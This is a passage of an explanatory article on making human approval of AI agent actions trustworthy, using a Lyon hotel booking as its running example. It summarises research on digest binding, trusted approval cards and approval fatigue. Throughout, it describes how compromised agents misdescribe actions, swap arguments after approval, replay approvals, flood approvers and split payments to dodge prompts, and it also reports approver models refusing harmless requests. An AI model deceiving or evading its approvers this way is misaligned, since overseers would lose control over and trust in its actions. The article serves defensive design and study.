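`h = H(Encode(domain, tool, operation, resource, arguments))`

Here `Encode` puts the request into canonical form. The paper uses h in zero-knowledge proofs that a request satisfies a policy, but h can equally well identify what a person has approved. For the Lyon booking, the software might hash this record:

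```json
{
  "domain": "hotel-bookings",
  "tool": "hotel_booking",
  "operation": "reserve_and_pay",
  "resource": "hotels.example/hotel-381/room-12",
  "arguments": {
    "arrival": "2027-05-12",
    "departure": "2027-05-14",
    "guests": 1,
    "total": { "amount": 330, "currency": "EUR" },
    "full_refund_until": "2027-05-10",
    "payee": "hotel-381",
    "card": "personal-card-1"
  }
}
```

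The traveller's device then signs the digest together with a single-use number n and an expiry time t:

`s = Sign(k, J({h, n, t}))`

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández also leave the number and the time out of h and put them in the public statement that their proof covers. Two requests for the same booking then have the same h, but each needs its own approval.

Anything that the signature doesn't cover can change after the traveller has approved:

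| Left out | What an agent could do with a valid approval |
|---|---|
| Price | Book the same room at €1650 a night |
| Payee | Send the €330 to another account |
| Card | Charge the company card |
| Refund date | Switch to a non-refundable rate |
| Expiry | Book weeks later, when the traveller has made other plans |
| Single-use number | Book a second, identical room |

European payment rules already require part of this. The code that authorises a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and a change to either must invalidate the code (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026, *Approve What, Exactly?*). For the Lyon booking, these rules would protect the €330 and the hotel's account but not the dates or the refund terms.

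Even a complete list of arguments may not determine what an approved call does. Suppose the record contains `"card": "default"`. If the traveller approves while the personal card is the default, and somebody then changes the default to the company card, the approved call charges the company card. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* describes this kind of failure as stale consent and proposes a dry run of risky actions. The software should therefore replace "default" with a particular card before it computes the digest.

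An approval may also need to depend on facts outside the call. In an example from UT Austin lecture slides, an agent publishes a make-up quiz. The approval covers the student, the opening times and a digest of the questions, and it is valid only if the quiz is still unpublished and nobody has attempted it. A similar condition for Lyon would be that the traveller has no other room for those nights. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system that cancels an approval if the relevant state changes. For example, if someone approves an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer permits the payment.

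### From the approved call to the executed call

A signed digest only helps if the service compares it with the call it is about to run. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández regard linking authorisation to execution as an open problem, because proof that a request was authorised doesn't show that the same request was later executed. A service can avoid most of this problem by storing the call it hashed and running that stored copy, whatever the agent sends afterwards.

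Many developers' tools don't tie an approval to the exact action that runs. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent runtimes, the software frameworks that run agents and pause them for approval. They could test this link between approval and action in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, and one failed only against someone who could alter its stored sessions. In the other four, the action could change after approval. With LangGraph and Agno, for example, anyone able to resume a paused task could substitute new arguments and reply "approve". In five mechanisms, someone could use an approval twice by restoring an earlier state of the task. These results are for default settings, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps.

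In the same researchers' reading, none of the runtimes produces a signed record of approval that an outsider could check. In the argument over €1800 a night, the operator of such a system would have only its own database entry to show that the traveller clicked "approve".

### "What you see is what you sign"

Effect binding doesn't help if the screen describes a different action from the one in the digest. The traveller might read "refundable room, €165 a night" and sign the digest of a non-refundable booking on the company card. The signature would be valid and match the non-refundable booking, so the service would execute it.

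The problem predates AI agents. Researchers on digital signatures call the requirement that the display match the signed content "what you see is what you sign". Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, takes the principle from a 2008 paper by Jøsang and AlFayyadh and notes that attacks on signed documents have repeatedly violated it. The usual remedy is a trusted path, in which a protected component reads the content and sends it directly to a screen that other software can't alter. Some banking devices and hardware wallets for cryptocurrency work this way.

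In February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which required several people to sign large transfers. The attackers altered the web interface of Bybit's wallet provider, Safe, so that the signers saw what looked like a routine transfer while they signed a transaction that gave the attackers control of the wallet. The signatures were genuine, and requiring more signers would have helped little if they had all relied on the same altered page. The signers' hardware devices reportedly didn't show the transaction in a form that was easy to interpret, so a separate screen is useful only if it explains what the signature will do.

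With AI agents, the untrusted component often writes the description of the action. In an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, a compromised agent describes a harmful action as harmless, or adds so much text that the harmful part is pushed out of view. The summary could also mislead without an attacker, if an agent working from text B leaves out the refund terms.

Trusted rendering is meant to prevent both problems by having software outside the agent's control generate the description from the call that will run. The agent can add an explanation, but it can't change the price, payee or card on the screen. Software can also get the display wrong. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) cites reports of coding agents whose prompts showed a path inside the user's workspace while a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) sent the change elsewhere.

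### Agent Step-Up

Kodathala and colleagues combine binding and trusted rendering in a system called Agent Step-Up (ASU). A gateway on a separate machine controls the agent's tools. For a booking that needs approval, it would work like this:

1. The agent sends the gateway the proposed call.
2. The gateway puts the call into canonical form, computes its digest h and stores it.
3. The traveller's phone gets a card from the gateway, generated from the stored call.
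4. If the traveller approves, the phone signs a challenge with a passkey, a private key protected by the device.
5. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and executes the stored call.

The challenge is:

`c = H(J({label, h, approval number, nonce, g}))`

The nonce is a fresh random value. If the traveller ticks "allow similar", g is the digest of the limits on that standing permission. Otherwise, g is empty. If the agent later submits different arguments, the gateway refuses to run anything.

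The card lists every recipient in its title, makes invisible characters visible and puts the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. In one example, a user asked for a report to be sent to their boss, and a compromised agent added a hidden copy to another address. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved when they saw the agent's description, which omitted the extra address, and all refused when they saw the card.

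The larger tests measure the benefit of binding separately from that of the card. Four kinds of attack changed or reused an action after approval. They succeeded every time when the approval named only a session or run, but never against ASU. In another test, the agent lied about its action in 609 combinations of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo. The attack succeeded in 54% of cases when a simulated approver saw the agent's description and in 3% when the approver compared ASU's card with the task. Those 3% were actions that the policy allowed without asking for approval.

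The card helped only an approver who relied on it. A simulated approver who trusted the agent's text whenever it appeared let through 54% of attacks even with the card on the screen. Without the agent's explanation, it let through 5%. Across all their tests, the language models caught 30% of attacks from the agent's description and 98% from the card, with or without the explanation.

The models also refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the card, and none when they saw the agent's description. Dummy text in the test messages, such as "report placeholder", caused most of these refusals. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

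A shorter card is easier to read, but it can hide important details. When the card showed only the payee and the amount, 20% of AgentDojo attacks got past a simulated approver who sometimes overlooked differences, compared with 6% with the full card. In these tests, the agent described its actions honestly. A card for the Lyon booking that showed only "Hotel 381, €330" would look the same for a refundable room and a non-refundable one.

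The separate phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted card on the agent's own machine. This was expected because the experiments never compromised that machine's display, whereas the Bybit attackers in effect compromised the web page that Bybit used. The phone also provides a signature that an outsider can verify. The page that shows the card must still show it accurately, because a passkey signs the challenge without displaying it.

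Kodathala and colleagues did not test any human approvers, and designed both the attacks and the defence. An automated approver would also need the traveller's original instruction, rather than text B, for comparison.

### Descriptions taken from commands and web pages

An approval card for a hotel booking is fairly easy to generate, because the call has separate fields for the price and the payment card. Weng studied the harder case of coding agents, which run commands whose effects may be difficult to read. Weng's prototype decodes the real command, describes its effects and ties the approval to the command's digest. If it can't work out what a command does, it reports this and asks for approval.

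Weng tested the prototype on two public collections of commands. In the first, which contains 1,330 ways to abuse ordinary programs, the prototype flagged 90.0% and let the rest through without a prompt because the programs were on its list of trusted tools. In the second, which contains 28,798 examples of normal use, it marked 87.0% as impossible to inspect. A shorter list of trusted tools would let fewer attacks through but cause more prompts. The prototype also refused all three commands that Weng swapped after approval. These tests assume that the agent can't bypass the check or alter the approval screen, but the prototype doesn't enforce either condition.

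*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to agents that use a web browser. The browser reads the destination, recipient and amount from the form it is about to submit, because a web page can put "Save draft" on a button that transfers money. The approval card appears in the browser's own interface, where the page can't change it, and "Deny" is the default. When the form is submitted, the browser checks the recipient and amount again and stops if either has changed.

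Across 293 trials with five language models, attacks succeeded 78% of the time without approval, 72% with an ordinary approval prompt and 0% with the card. The ordinary prompt stopped few attacks because it repeated whatever label the attacker had put on the button. Agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card and 80% without any approval.

The 0% depends on a simulated person who refuses every action that the software marks as high risk. The software caught all the attacks in the test, but the test didn't measure whether real people would heed its warnings. Some samples were also very small, with only seven trials for one model.

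This design would have two problems with the Lyon booking. It marks an action as high risk if the amount doesn't appear in the user's instruction. The traveller wrote €180, but the total is €330, so a correct booking could trigger a warning. The reported test had no wrongly blocked tasks, but its legitimate tasks generally involved no payment or used an amount the user had supplied. The final check would also miss a change from a refundable rate to a non-refundable one at the same price, because it compares the recipient and the amount but not the refund terms.

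### When the exact action looks harmless

A person may approve the wrong action even when its description is complete and true. Suppose an agent uses the company card to buy a hotel voucher and later asks to pay for the Lyon room with that voucher. The traveller sees the right hotel, dates and price, but no mention of the company card. Only the earlier purchase shows that the booking breaks the ban on using that card.

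In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested prompts on problems of this kind. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups, and each person made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's restrictions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
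| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact arguments, original restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People who saw the exact arguments still approved 43.3% of the unsafe actions, and effect binding would have ensured that those actions ran exactly as approved. The third prompt did better, but it added both the restriction and the log, so the study can't show which helped. After statistical adjustment, stating the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but this benefit is uncertain because the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

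The fourth prompt quotes the user's restriction word for word, so the approval system needs the original instruction, perhaps from a delegation token. For the Lyon booking, the traveller might see:

> You asked: "Book a refundable hotel room in Lyon for 12–14 May, at most €180 a night, and do not pay with the company card."
>
> Hotel 381, Lyon, Wed 12 to Fri 14 May 2027, 2 nights
>
> €165 a night, €330 in total, full refund until 10 May
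>
> Payment: hotel voucher, bought yesterday with the company card

The last line depends on software that records where the voucher came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor for this purpose, and in a separate test it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. If the monitor had missed the voucher's origin, the traveller would have seen an ordinary payment.

### Approval by habit

Even good approval prompts lose much of their value if people see too many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

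Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding tool. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and Anthropic replaced one ordinary prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

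Those testers did much worse than the volunteers in Hossain's study, who refused at least 45% of unsafe actions with every prompt. One likely reason is that half of the actions in that study were unsafe, so people had reason to look for problems. In everyday use, dangerous requests are rare and easy to miss. But Anthropic's testers weren't protecting their own work, and the company was arguing for an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

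Other research suggests that busy people often stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 problem reports it studied. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts with too little information. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. Repeated approvals may therefore reflect habit or fatigue, not growing trust, according to the study.

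A compromised agent can exploit this by asking for approval again and again. Kodathala and colleagues could measure such flooding in seven runtimes, and none of them limited it. ASU allows one pending card per session and locks the agent out after three refusals, but flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated approver.

The obvious remedy is to ask only about consequential actions. ASU can ask when a recipient is new, when an amount exceeds a threshold or when an action would destroy something. It also adds up recent actions, so an agent can't avoid a prompt by splitting a large payment into small ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether the user could undo an action, since some actions may be much easier to undo than others of the same type. For example, a mistaken hotel booking is much less serious if the user can cancel it for free until 10 May.

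Showing users fewer approval prompts doesn't necessarily make a system safer. Kodathala and colleagues simulated users who became more likely to approve with each prompt. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked about every action, 62% when it asked about none, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Under the last policy, most successful attacks used actions that needed no approval. The ranking of the policies changed with how quickly users were assumed to tire of prompts, so these figures don't show which policy would work best for real people.

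People may also pay more attention to a whole plan than to separate commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

A model can also do the routine reviewing. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a model judges a coding agent's command from a report of its effects, and the system keeps the changes if the model approves. This suits files that the system can restore, but a hotel usually can't let an agent charge a card as a test.

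For the Lyon trip, the agents could search and compare rooms without asking, and the traveller would approve the final booking once. The rule for when to ask should cover more than price. If approval were required only for payments above €400, an agent could book a €330 non-refundable room on the company card without showing the traveller anything.
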